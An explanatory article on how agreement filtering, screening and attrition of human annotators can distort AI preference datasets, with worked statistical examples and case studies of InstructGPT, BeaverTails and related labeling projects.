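# Annotator Attrition and Agreement Filtering in AI Preference Data

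## How annotators drop out of preference data, and how that can create agreement

Annotator attrition and agreement filtering are two ways people disappear from the data that AI developers use to teach their systems human preferences. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A collection of these judgments is a preference dataset. The people who make the judgments, usually for pay, are annotators, also called labelers, raters or crowd workers. Developers use their choices to represent the views of a larger target population, such as the model's future users or the general public.

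Preference datasets can lose annotators through agreement filtering, in which developers and their contractors reject or dismiss annotators who agree too little with the researchers or with each other, or discount their labels. Other annotators leave by choice, which survey statisticians call attrition. Neither necessarily does harm. If the people who leave think like the people who stay, the dataset gets smaller but its averages don't change. But if people with a certain view are more likely to leave, the remaining data shows more agreement than exists in the target population, and a model trained on it learns that exaggerated agreement.

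### How a choice becomes a score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, then turn it into an assistant in a second stage called post-training. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most developers rely heavily at this stage on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to train the first model.

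Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes data collection from the buyer's side. A developer usually buys labels from a data company. They agree on long, detailed instructions covering corner cases and priorities, and the company then delivers the labels in weekly batches. A small contract, worth about half a million dollars, might run for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Some labels are therefore routinely lost before anyone asks whose they were. Outsiders can rarely check whose labels were dropped because, as of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

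The annotator reads a conversation, compares two replies and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators could not mark a tie. Before training, developers commonly keep only which reply was chosen and which was rejected, so an annotator who barely prefers A counts as much as one who finds B dangerous.

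From these pairs developers train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for each reply. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the training rule from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then

P(an annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. If A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss over the dataset.

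Suppose now that many annotators compare the same two replies and 70% of them prefer A. The best-fitting lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 95% prefer A, it is about 2.9. The language model then trains to produce replies that score well, so a larger lead means a stronger push towards replies like A. The formula gives the same 0.85 whether seven people in ten firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, or everybody wavers and picks A seven times in ten. And the average runs over the labels in the dataset, with no term for the people who left it. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly, but the pairs come from annotators all the same.)

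### What human labels are for in 2026

For much of this labeling, developers now have a capable AI model choose between the two replies instead of a person, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one human preference costs 1 to 10 dollars or more and an AI preference less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on either human-labeled or AI-labeled (synthetic) comparisons, at 1.30 dollars per human example and one or two cents per synthetic one. At every budget tested for both, up to 1,000 dollars, the synthetic data matched or beat every human source. Human helpfulness data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only once the human budget reached 13,000 dollars, and human summarization data never caught up.

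For ordinary helpfulness, the economic case for human labels is weak at small budgets. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels have more noise but much less bias than AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that AI feedback replaces the probability that a human prefers one reply with the probability that an AI judge does, so any bias in the judge shifts the training target.

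Safety is one area where developers still pay for people. Anthropic, in the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists three jobs for its crowd workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behavior. Safety is also where sincere people disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health prompts on eight criteria. Their consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, lay between 0.09 and 0.30. It was worst for suicide and self-harm. In interviews the psychiatrists described coherent approaches to their craft, which put safety first, or the patient's engagement, or cultural context. A rule that dropped whoever agreed least with the other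 two would improve the consistency score and delete one of three schools of practice. (Three raters cannot show how common each school is.)

For personalization, AI simulators can also guess what a given person would prefer, but they guess better for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a team at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill allocated a limited number of human labels mainly to a designated group and to the people whom the simulators represented badly. Human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive quality between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on true labels. The method depends on the badly represented people still being in the annotator pool.

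Developers also use human judgments as the standard for evaluating models and checking AI judges, and the panels can be tiny. Banerjee and colleagues used an AI judge to score their trained models and validated it against two annotators, both co-authors, on 50 comparisons per task. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI, six annotators working in pairs checked 90 of the judge's labels. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% agreement between annotators. This is somewhat reassuring, but with so few people, replacing one annotator could change the standard used to check the judge.

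### The points of loss

An applicant might think chatbots refuse too much and prefer a frank answer about drug doses to a polite refusal. Her preferences can drop out of the data at several stages.

Annotators can first drop out at screening, which includes any test they must pass before they get the job. Crowdsourcing platforms commonly let employers require a minimum acceptance rate on earlier jobs, typically 95%, so previous employers have already filtered the applicants. Many projects also ask sample questions and compare applicants' answers with reference answers. If the researchers wrote the reference answers and some of the questions concern drugs, the test measures applicants' opinions about drugs as well as how careful they are.

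Annotators who are admitted to a project can still be removed from it. Project managers test them with attention checks, questions with known answers, and repeated questions, or compare their labels with those of their peers. Annotators may not know what counts against them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes "loss of access to work" and "unclear evaluation metrics" among its headings on working conditions.

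She may also quit, or stay enrolled but do very little, as workers did in the projects behind OpenAI's WebGPT and Anthropic's early assistant. This becomes selective attrition if her reasons relate to her views, for instance if she is repeatedly instructed to prefer refusals that she finds silly.

Finally, an annotator's labels may be dropped even if she keeps her job. Under majority vote, two colleagues who prefer the refusal outvote her, and the published dataset records only the winner. Developers may also delete the whole item if annotators disagree about it. Both practices have carried over to AI labeling. Banerjee and colleagues drew 32 votes per pair from their AI labeler, kept the majority's winner and removed the ties.

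The best count of how often researchers take these steps covers research datasets in general, and only about 13% of those involve comparisons or preferences. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract the reported details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers reported filtering after annotation for 28% of the tasks up to 2021 and 24% from 2022 on. Reported screening of crowd workers fell from 24% of tasks to 18% between the same periods, but crowdsourcing itself fell from 47% to 25%. Among tasks that did use crowd workers, the counts imply that screening rose from about half to roughly two thirds. About one task in eight used majority vote, and fewer than one in a hundred kept the full distribution of labels.

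In the audit, 72% of crowd-annotated papers on subjective and social language, such as hate speech or stance, reported filtering or validating the labels, compared with 62.5% of other crowd-annotated papers. Reported quality control is thus more common where disagreement is most likely to be sincere. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a step may have happened even if a paper doesn't report it. Their 26-category scheme also has no entry for annotators who quit, so a paper could get a perfect reporting score without mentioning attrition.

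A person's retention probability is the chance that she is still in the data after every stage, so losses compound. If three stages are independent, someone with a 90% chance of getting through each has a 73% chance of reaching the final dataset, while someone with a 70% chance at each has a 34% chance. The first person is about twice as likely to be included, even though no single stage looks severe. Survey statisticians estimate retention probabilities to test long-running studies, such as the US Panel Study of Income Dynamics, for biased dropout and to reweight the people who remain.

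### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of judgments on which two people, or an annotator and a reference answer, match. If two annotators compare 100 pairs of replies, and both choose the first reply in 45 pairs and the second in 35, their agreement rate is (45 + 35)/100 = 80%.

Some of that agreement would arise even if they ignored the text. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

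κ = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two people would agree if each chose at random but picked each option as often as they actually did. Suppose the 20 disagreements split evenly, so each annotator chose the first reply 55 times. By chance, they would both choose the first with probability 0.55 × 0.55 and both choose the second with probability 0.45 × 0.45, for a total of 0.505. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

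Suppose the same two people now label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. Both say "safe" for 78, both say "unsafe" for 2, and they again differ on 20, ten each way. The agreement rate is still 80%. But each says "safe" 88 times, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, and kappa is only 0.05. They agree that most replies are safe, but they rarely agree on which ones are unsafe.

The same gap appears in real data. In the helpfulness comparisons of Banerjee and colleagues, the two human annotators agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58, while two AI judges agreed more often (84%) but had a lower kappa (0.44). Kunilovskaya and colleagues found an extreme case when checking their own coding. No paper in their test set reported annotators' political orientation, so their coders' perfect agreement on that category was uninformative.

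Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't identify the source of the agreement that remains. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, humans and AI models judged the outcomes of the same 90 items. Two leading models from different companies gave identical labels on 67 items, with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.17 between humans. Anyone who had tested the AI judges only against each other would have called them reliable. A group can agree because its members judge correctly, because they share the same habits, or because those who disagreed are no longer in it.

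### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can reproduce the last of these. Suppose a large pool of annotators is split into two camps, with 70% in one and 30% in the other. Each annotator takes a 100-item test, and for each item the project manager compares the answer with that of a randomly drawn peer. On 80 ordinary items, any two people agree 90% of the time. On the other 20, which are contested, people always agree within their camp and never across camps.

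A majority annotator can expect 80 × 0.9 = 72 agreements on the ordinary items. On the contested items, she is paired with another majority annotator 70% of the time, which adds 20 × 0.7 = 14, for an expected agreement rate of 86%. A minority annotator also gets 72, plus 20 × 0.3 = 6, for a rate of 78%. Both are equally careful, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from the sizes of their groups.

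The manager sets the cutoff at 82%. Individual scores scatter around the expected values because the draw of peers and the ordinary disagreements involve luck. The variance is 80 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.2 for the ordinary items and 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2 for the contested ones. It is the same for both camps, and the standard deviation is √11.4, about 3.4 points. The cutoff lies four points below the majority's mean and four points above the minority's, or 1.18 standard deviations in each case. Under the normal approximation, 88% of the majority and 12% of the minority pass. (Counting a score of exactly 82 as a pass or as a fail shifts each figure by about three points.)

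| Camp | Share of the pool | Expected agreement | Share of the camp kept | Share of the pool after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 86% | 88% | 95% |
| Minority | 30% | 78% | 12% | 5% |

Of every 1,000 annotators, about 617 from the majority and 35 from the minority remain, so the minority's share has fallen from 30% to a little over 5%.

Before the filter, two randomly chosen annotators agreed on a contested item with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and their agreement rate over all 100 items was 83.6%. After the filter, they agree on a contested item with probability of about 0.90, and the overall rate is 90%. If each reply wins about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa rises from 0.67 to 0.80, so correcting for chance does not remove the increase. Nobody in the pool has changed their mind, but a report on the finished dataset could truthfully state that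 agreement is high.

The contested items now show the same 90% agreement as the ordinary ones, so nobody could tell from statistics on the filtered labels that they were ever disputed. In a reward model, the majority's preferred reply leads by about 2.9, up from 0.85. If three annotators label each item and the majority vote decides, the minority view wins 22% of the contested items in the original pool but only 1% in the filtered pool.

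The result depends on how the manager makes the comparison. If the manager compares each annotator with one random peer for the whole test, about 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority get a peer from their own camp and pass. The minority's share then falls only to 16%. If the manager instead uses reference answers from someone in the majority camp, the expected scores are 92% for the majority and 72% for the minority, and practically every minority annotator fails.

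It also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the camps are stable, meaning that the same people dissent on every contested item. If everyone instead decided afresh on each item, choosing the majority's side 70% of the time, all annotators would have the same expected score, and the filter would remove annotators without changing the balance of opinion. The second is that the test contains contested items. More than 99% of each camp would pass a test of 100 ordinary items, so a project that wants to measure care can leave questions of opinion out of the test. The third is that everyone answers sincerely, which no real project can count on.

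Published cases show measured agreement changing in this way, though not always for this reason. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between two annotators rose from 0.38 on a full collection of texts to 0.49 on a subset filtered by a third annotator's behavior. The paper warns against treating 0.49 as a corrected value, because it describes only the retained subset and the possible causes of the rise cannot be separated using the data.

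Selection can also lower measured agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges of software texts, including the notes that programmers attach to code changes. The AI judges seemed to outperform humans on the items that divided human raters most. The researchers then selected contested items using the ratings of all but one human, and put that person in the AI judge's place. On contested code summaries, the held-out human gained the same apparent advantage. Choosing items because certain people disagree on them lowers those people's agreement scores and makes anyone whose ratings weren't used in the choice look better by comparison.

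Readers can't tell from a high agreement score alone whether the annotators agreed or the dissenters left. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, goes further and argues that achieving high agreement scores requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels. That claim is too strong, because clearer instructions and easier items also raise agreement, and on the 80 ordinary items in the example, agreement was high from the start.

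### The case for removing people

Unfiltered data includes answers from spam annotators, who respond without doing the task. They distort the data just as a biased filter does, by making real consensus look weaker than it is. Suppose that a tenth of the pool clicks at random. On an ordinary item from the example, where about 95% of sincere annotators prefer the same reply, the share drops to 90% and the lead that a reward model learns shrinks from 2.9 to 2.2. Jafari and colleagues defend the value of disagreement, but they also cite simulations in which low levels of random noise badly degraded reward models. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used source of human preferences produced much worse models than another, and that restricting the topics and removing duplicates did not close the gap.

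Leaving preference data unfiltered does not guarantee fair representation. Careless answers can hurt a minority group of annotators most, because it has fewer labels. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates separate answers for each group of annotators. In its simulations, the minority had a quarter as much data as the majority, and the accuracy of the minority's estimated answers fell by about 4% on average as the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%.

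The example suggests that a lenient cutoff would serve both aims. On two-option items, a random clicker agrees with peers about 50% of the time, far below the minority's 78%. If a tenth of the pool clicks at random, a 65% cutoff removes nearly all of the clickers and keeps more than 99% of each camp. The strict 82% cutoff does worse in this pool than before, because the clickers lower every sincere annotator's agreement score. It rejects almost half of the majority and about 97% of the minority, whose share ends below 3%.

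Spammers can agree with their peers more often than careful annotators do. In the safety task above, where annotators call 88% of replies safe, someone who marks everything "safe" without reading agrees with her peers 88% of the time. She passes an 82% agreement threshold that a careful dissenter might fail, and she can be identified only by her kappa, which is zero. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports this pattern on subjective tasks, where spam annotators often answer less randomly than sincere ones and several common filters remove people with minority opinions instead of the spammers.

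## InstructGPT: hiring labelers who agree with the researchers

OpenAI made agreement with its own researchers a condition of hiring annotators for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It trained GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions, on the annotators' rankings of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the hiring in detail that few developers have matched since. OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test.

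### The four criteria

Earlier OpenAI projects had mostly asked annotators to judge summaries. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from customers and sometimes touched on controversial topics, so OpenAI wanted people who would notice potentially harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The researchers judged candidates on four criteria:

1. *Flagging sensitive content.* The researchers collected prompts and answers, some of them sensitive, meaning "anything that could elicit strong negative feelings". This included toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. They labeled the collection themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
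2. *Ranking answers.* Candidates ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
3. *Writing answers.* Candidates replied to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
4. *Self-assessment.* Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographics, and used this question to assemble a team that could cover many areas between them.

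The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two criteria and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. They made the final choice of labelers subjectively, from anonymized results.

Some of this measures skill. An annotator who doesn't recognize a slur has missed something rather than disagreed, and a person can correctly predict that a text will upset others without being upset by it. But the researchers also counted judgmental and political text as sensitive, and people draw that line in different places. A candidate who takes a blunt remark about religion for ordinary conversation would score lower because of an opinion. Ranking by overall quality also rewards candidates who share the researchers' taste. Only the self-assessment favors a varied team.

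The 75% cutoff was demanding in one respect and lax in another. In OpenAI's earlier summarization work, researchers had agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so candidates may have needed to match the researchers roughly as often as the researchers matched one another. But two people who each match the researchers' yes-or-no flags 75% of the time, and whose departures are unrelated, agree with each other only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A cutoff at this level can pull a team towards the researchers without making its members much alike. (The developers of BeaverTails, a later safety dataset, set theirs at 90%.)

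To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by one annotator each, so no majority vote could overrule her. She ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so her opinion on a single prompt could reach the reward model as 6 to 36 comparisons, minus any ties. The hiring test is therefore the most likely place for dissenting views to have been lost. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed it, or on which criterion, so nobody can estimate a retention probability from the paper.

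### Screened annotators agreed less

The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), less often than the unscreened ones, who agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). If the test had produced a like-minded team, the screened group should have agreed more. OpenAI had hired the unscreened annotators from the same vendors to learn whether people who had not helped to train InstructGPT would also like its outputs.

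Arithmetically, agreement filtering should have produced the opposite result. The margins of error are narrow enough that this is unlikely to be due to chance in which comparisons were chosen. It is harder to rule out chance in who was hired, since a few unusual annotators can shift a small team's average.

The two groups may also have done different work. The unscreened annotators produced no training data, so their judgments came from evaluation, which compared InstructGPT's answers with those of the much weaker GPT-3. Such choices are often easy, whereas most of the training comparisons were between answers from models at the same stage of training. OpenAI also told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues don't specify which comparisons they used to calculate each agreement rate,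 so either difference could explain part of the gap. The test may also have worked as OpenAI hoped, selecting people who notice more in a text and so find more to disagree about.

Because both groups came from the same vendors, the comparison cannot reveal whose views the vendors' own recruitment had already missed. And an agreement rate over all prompts says little about values, because few of the prompts involved any. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. In the reward model's training set, 1.1% of prompts asked for a moral judgment, 6.9% had sensitive content and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. (The categories can overlap, and OpenAI did not check every prompt for every category.)

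If the screening had been as harsh as the strict filter in the two-camps example, which raised agreement on contested items from 58% to 90%, and had affected every sensitive prompt but no others, overall agreement would have risen by 6.9% of 32 points, or 2.2 points. If it had affected only the prompts that asked for moral judgments, the rise would have been about a third of a point, well within the margin of error. OpenAI's figures are therefore compatible with a severe loss of moral dissent, although they are evidence against a team that agreed unusually often about stories and brainstorming.

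### What the reward models could predict

OpenAI also tested whether a reward model learns only the preferences of the particular people who trained it. The researchers divided the annotators into five groups with about the same amount of data each, trained a reward model on four groups, and checked how often it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out in turn. The models predicted 69.6% of choices in the left-out groups (±0.9 points) and 72.4% in the groups they had learned from (±0.4). (An appendix to the paper attaches the two figures to the opposite conditions, evidently by mistake, since the text calls the result for left-out groups a small decrease.)

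The drop of only 2.8 points suggests that the reward model did not mainly learn the personal quirks of the annotators who supplied its training data. Two annotators agreed about 73% of the time, and the model predicted a new annotator's choices almost as well as that.

The five-group test is much weaker evidence about minority opinions. Everyone in the five groups had passed the screening, so the test did not include the people whom the screening rejected. It would also have trouble detecting a division among those who passed. If the annotators split into the two camps of the example, and each group contained the same mixture, the left-out group would resemble the other four. The model would then predict all five groups about equally well, while getting the minority wrong on contested prompts in every group. To find such a division, the researchers would have had to group people by their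 views, or report accuracy for each annotator separately on the sensitive prompts.

The unscreened annotators also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. But the preference was lopsided, with annotators choosing the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of direct comparisons. GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and people with very different moral views can agree that this is bad.

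Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to a specific group, mostly its annotators and researchers, and call for more study of broader groups of users and of prompts on which people disagree. They also point out that the researchers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. Some of the team's agreement may therefore come from training on the job rather than from filtering out annotators.

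A more direct test would have been to pay some of the rejected candidates to label the same comparisons as the hired labelers, and compare the two groups on sensitive prompts alone. This would have cost little, since the candidates were already available.

### Nineteen survey replies

OpenAI sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey, and 19 people answered. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Nearly 90% had a university degree, and nobody was 65 or older.

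The survey also has a nonresponse problem, since only 19 of about 40 labelers replied. For example, 14 of the 19 respondents were under 35, so the share for the whole team could range from about 35%, if none of the other 21 were under 35, to about 88%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the data don't rule them out.

The answers to the satisfaction questions call for even more caution. Every respondent was glad to have done the task, and about nine in ten thought the pay was fair. Annotators who disliked the task had less reason to fill in a voluntary survey for the people who assigned it, and any who had already quit may never have received the survey.

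OpenAI's demographic questions covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics, religion or moral views. Even a full set of replies therefore could not have shown whether screening labelers for agreement with the researchers had favored people with particular opinions. OpenAI would also have needed replies from rejected candidates to determine this.

### Choosing the test questions

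OpenAI had chosen its test questions differently three years earlier. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the older model GPT-2 to write cheerful or vivid continuations of stories and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators picked the best of four candidate texts, and Scale AI managed quality. Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted annotators and collected many test questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into the freelancers' ordinary work and removed those who did badly on them.

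Afterwards, two of the researchers labeled a sample of the same items, and the team computed how often different pairs of people chose the same text:

| Who chose the same text | Positive sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

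Even the researchers, who designed the task and were trying to be consistent, disagreed on almost four items in ten. Ziegler and colleagues explain that each summary tends to have some flaw, and honest people weigh accuracy, grammar and coverage differently. This makes bad annotators hard to detect quickly. If Scale AI had tested freelancers on randomly chosen items, it would have penalized many honest ones. Testing them only on items that trusted annotators agreed on avoids much of that.

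Screening annotators for agreement does not guarantee that they do the task as intended. On the Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with each other somewhat more than they agreed with the researchers, and the trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Annotators preferred its output to summaries written by humans 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many annotators were mainly checking for copied sentences, which is fast and catches most inaccuracies. Annotators who share a shortcut like this can pass an agreement test as long as it leads them to the same answers the trusted annotators gave.

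Researchers at Meta used a stricter version of the idea to hire people to evaluate a model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* that they chose 29 of 1,000 applicants from the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. Applicants needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, a 99% approval rate and an address in one of six mainly English-speaking countries. The screening questions came from Reddit and question-and-answer sites. Four researchers compared two answers to each of 200 questions, and the team kept ten that required careful reading and on which all four preferred the same answer.

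Applicants had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time, with half a point for answering that neither reply was better. On ten questions, that means scoring at least nine points. Someone who picks one of the two replies at random has about a 1% chance of passing. Even a few such people would matter in a team of 29, so the researchers also read applicants' written reasons and rejected the nonsensical ones. Careful applicants who would agree with the researchers on 90% of such questions pass the agreement test only 74% of the time. But if these failures are unrelated to their opinions, rejecting them makes the team smaller without making it more one-sided.

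Unanimity helps because judges rarely all agree on a contested question. If a share q of people prefers one of two answers, four judges drawn at random from them are unanimous with probability

q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴.

An ordinary item, on which 95% of people prefer the same answer, has an 81% chance of being kept. An item that divides people 70 to 30 has a 25% chance. If a fifth of the available items are contested in this way, only about 7% of the kept items will be, so the test mostly measures whether people read carefully.

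The calculation assumes that the judges differ as much as the population does. But four colleagues at the same company may all belong to the majority and so agree on every contested item. Contested items then make up 23% of the test, slightly more than before the selection, and each one counts against the minority. A project that uses unanimous items should therefore choose judges who disagree about other things.

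InstructGPT's screening test for labelers used sensitive content, where opinions differ most, because questions on neutral topics can't show whether someone will notice a veiled insult. Ouyang and colleagues don't mention discarding items on which the researchers themselves disagreed. OpenAI could have scored labelers only on sensitive items on which a varied panel was unanimous.

### What developers have disclosed since

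Developers have since mostly stopped publishing this kind of information. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, for answers to ten questions, one of which was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Chalkidis found substantial answers to that question only in the early documents on InstructGPT, Anthropic's first assistant and Meta's Llama 2.

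For Llama 2, Meta tested candidates on reading, writing and their alignment with its guidelines on sensitive topics. Chalkidis could not establish whether these tests applied to the annotators who compared answers or only to those who wrote them. OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models, Google's on Gemma and Alibaba's on Qwen did not cover the subject. Google said it considered diversity in certain data projects for Gemini, but did not make clear whether these included preference data.

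Chalkidis suggests several causes besides commercial secrecy. Developers' reports now concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities, the basic labeling methods may not have changed enough to seem worth describing, and AI feedback has replaced much of the human labeling.

Anthropic still reports on its crowd workers, but briefly. In the documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, it described their tasks and explained that outside data work platforms engaged and managed them. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section of less than a page on crowd workers, and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 has no more than that on the subject. This leaves little room for cutoffs, test questions or the number of people rejected.

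When a vendor does the filtering, the developer may not have those details either. In 2019 Scale AI threw away the labels of poorly performing freelancers before delivery, and Ziegler and colleagues note that customers did not see this part of the process. Their paper counts only the labels they used.

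## BeaverTails: requiring 90 percent agreement on what is harmful

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety dataset whose annotators had to agree with the researchers 90% of the time, both in a hiring test and in samples of their daily work. OpenAI's soft cutoff when hiring for InstructGPT was 75%. The BeaverTails researchers, at Peking University, also reported how agreement changed during the project.

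The researchers started with provocative questions, many from a collection published by Anthropic, and used language models to generate several answers to each. Annotators labeled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. They also ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A precise recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. The larger of the two releases has about 334,000 safety labels on 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs, and 362,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

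### Two weeks of rejected batches

A labeling company, AIJet Data, recruited the annotators. Candidates had to score at least 90% on a test graded against the researchers' own answers, and about 70 of roughly 200 remained. Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the rest failed the test and how many lost interest, or whether the test covered contested topics.

AIJet's reviewers checked each annotator's finished batch and passed it to the researchers, who sampled at least 10% of it. The researchers accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample, and at least two of them had to inspect a batch before rejecting it. They didn't require 100% agreement because that was unrealistic, would not have been commercially viable for AIJet, and risked adding more of their own biases to the data. The 90% threshold also carries this risk of bias, though to a lesser degree.

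Annotators can disagree with the researchers on rare topics and still pass. An annotator who makes careless mistakes on 4% of pairs can sincerely disagree on another 6% and still expect to reach the 90% cutoff. If gun control comes up in one pair in a hundred, her views on it won't make her batch fail. Offensive language comes up far more often, so a looser view of it might make her batch fail.

For the first two weeks the researchers rejected every batch, and AIJet urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. At the time, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers about how correct an answer must be to count as harmless, and about how an assistant should handle sensitive topics such as marijuana legalization or gun control. Much of the early ranking data became unusable, because the researchers considered a ranking meaningful only if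 the safety labels behind it were right.

The researchers decided that their criteria had been too simple and split the task in two. In the first stage, annotators checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and labeled it safe only if none applied. In the second, they ranked answers that already had safety labels, and had to put every safe answer above every unsafe one. Annotators could flag a label they thought was wrong, but the researchers decided how to respond. Over two months, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

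### Three explanations for the rise

Ji and colleagues call the two-stage task a significant factor in the improvement and report that it raised agreement by approximately 15%. Agreement rose by 25 points, from 65% to 90%, measured between the midpoints of the two ranges. The new task accounts for about 60% of that rise if they mean 15 percentage points, or about 40% if they mean 15% of the earlier rate, which leaves a good part of the rise to other causes in both cases.

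Better instructions can certainly have an effect of this size. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 crowd workers to three groups of 20, who labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They had chosen posts that had divided earlier annotators. People who gave their personal opinion agreed 73.9% of the time, and people who received a one-sentence definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time. With detailed guidelines, agreement was 93.7%, and kappa rose from 0.15 with the short definition to 0.78. Nobody had screened these workers for agreement or rejected their work. (They were free to withdraw, and Röttger and colleagues don't mention whether anyone did. If people who disliked the long guidelines quit, part of the gap would be selective attrition.)

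*Safe RLHF* (2023), a related project from the same research group, supports the same conclusion. Researchers approved at least 90% of annotators' work when helpfulness and harmlessness were separate questions, but approval fell below 80% when annotators had to combine the two in one ranking. That drop is hard to attribute to a change of staff, although the annotators may have had less practice with the combined question.

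Splitting the task may also have changed how the researchers measured agreement. If they counted agreement category by category, someone who disagreed with them on one of the 14 categories for every pair would still score 13/14, or 93%. If they counted only the final label, safe or unsafe, the same person could score far lower. Ji and colleagues don't specify which method they used.

Selection of annotators is a weaker explanation for the rise in agreement. AIJet gave the hiring test before it contracted the annotators, so the test affected the initial level of agreement but not the later rise. Since every batch failed at first, AIJet also had no group that reliably reached 90% agreement to keep while dismissing the rest. It may still have replaced the weakest annotators, and some may have quit after two weeks of rejections. Ji and colleagues report a team of 70 but don't say whether anyone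 left.

Oddly, people who had agreed with the researchers on 90% of the hiring test agreed with them on only 60–70% of the real work. The test questions may have been easier or left out the rankings. If so, the test probably removed fewer people with unusual views on drugs or guns than you would expect from its high cutoff.

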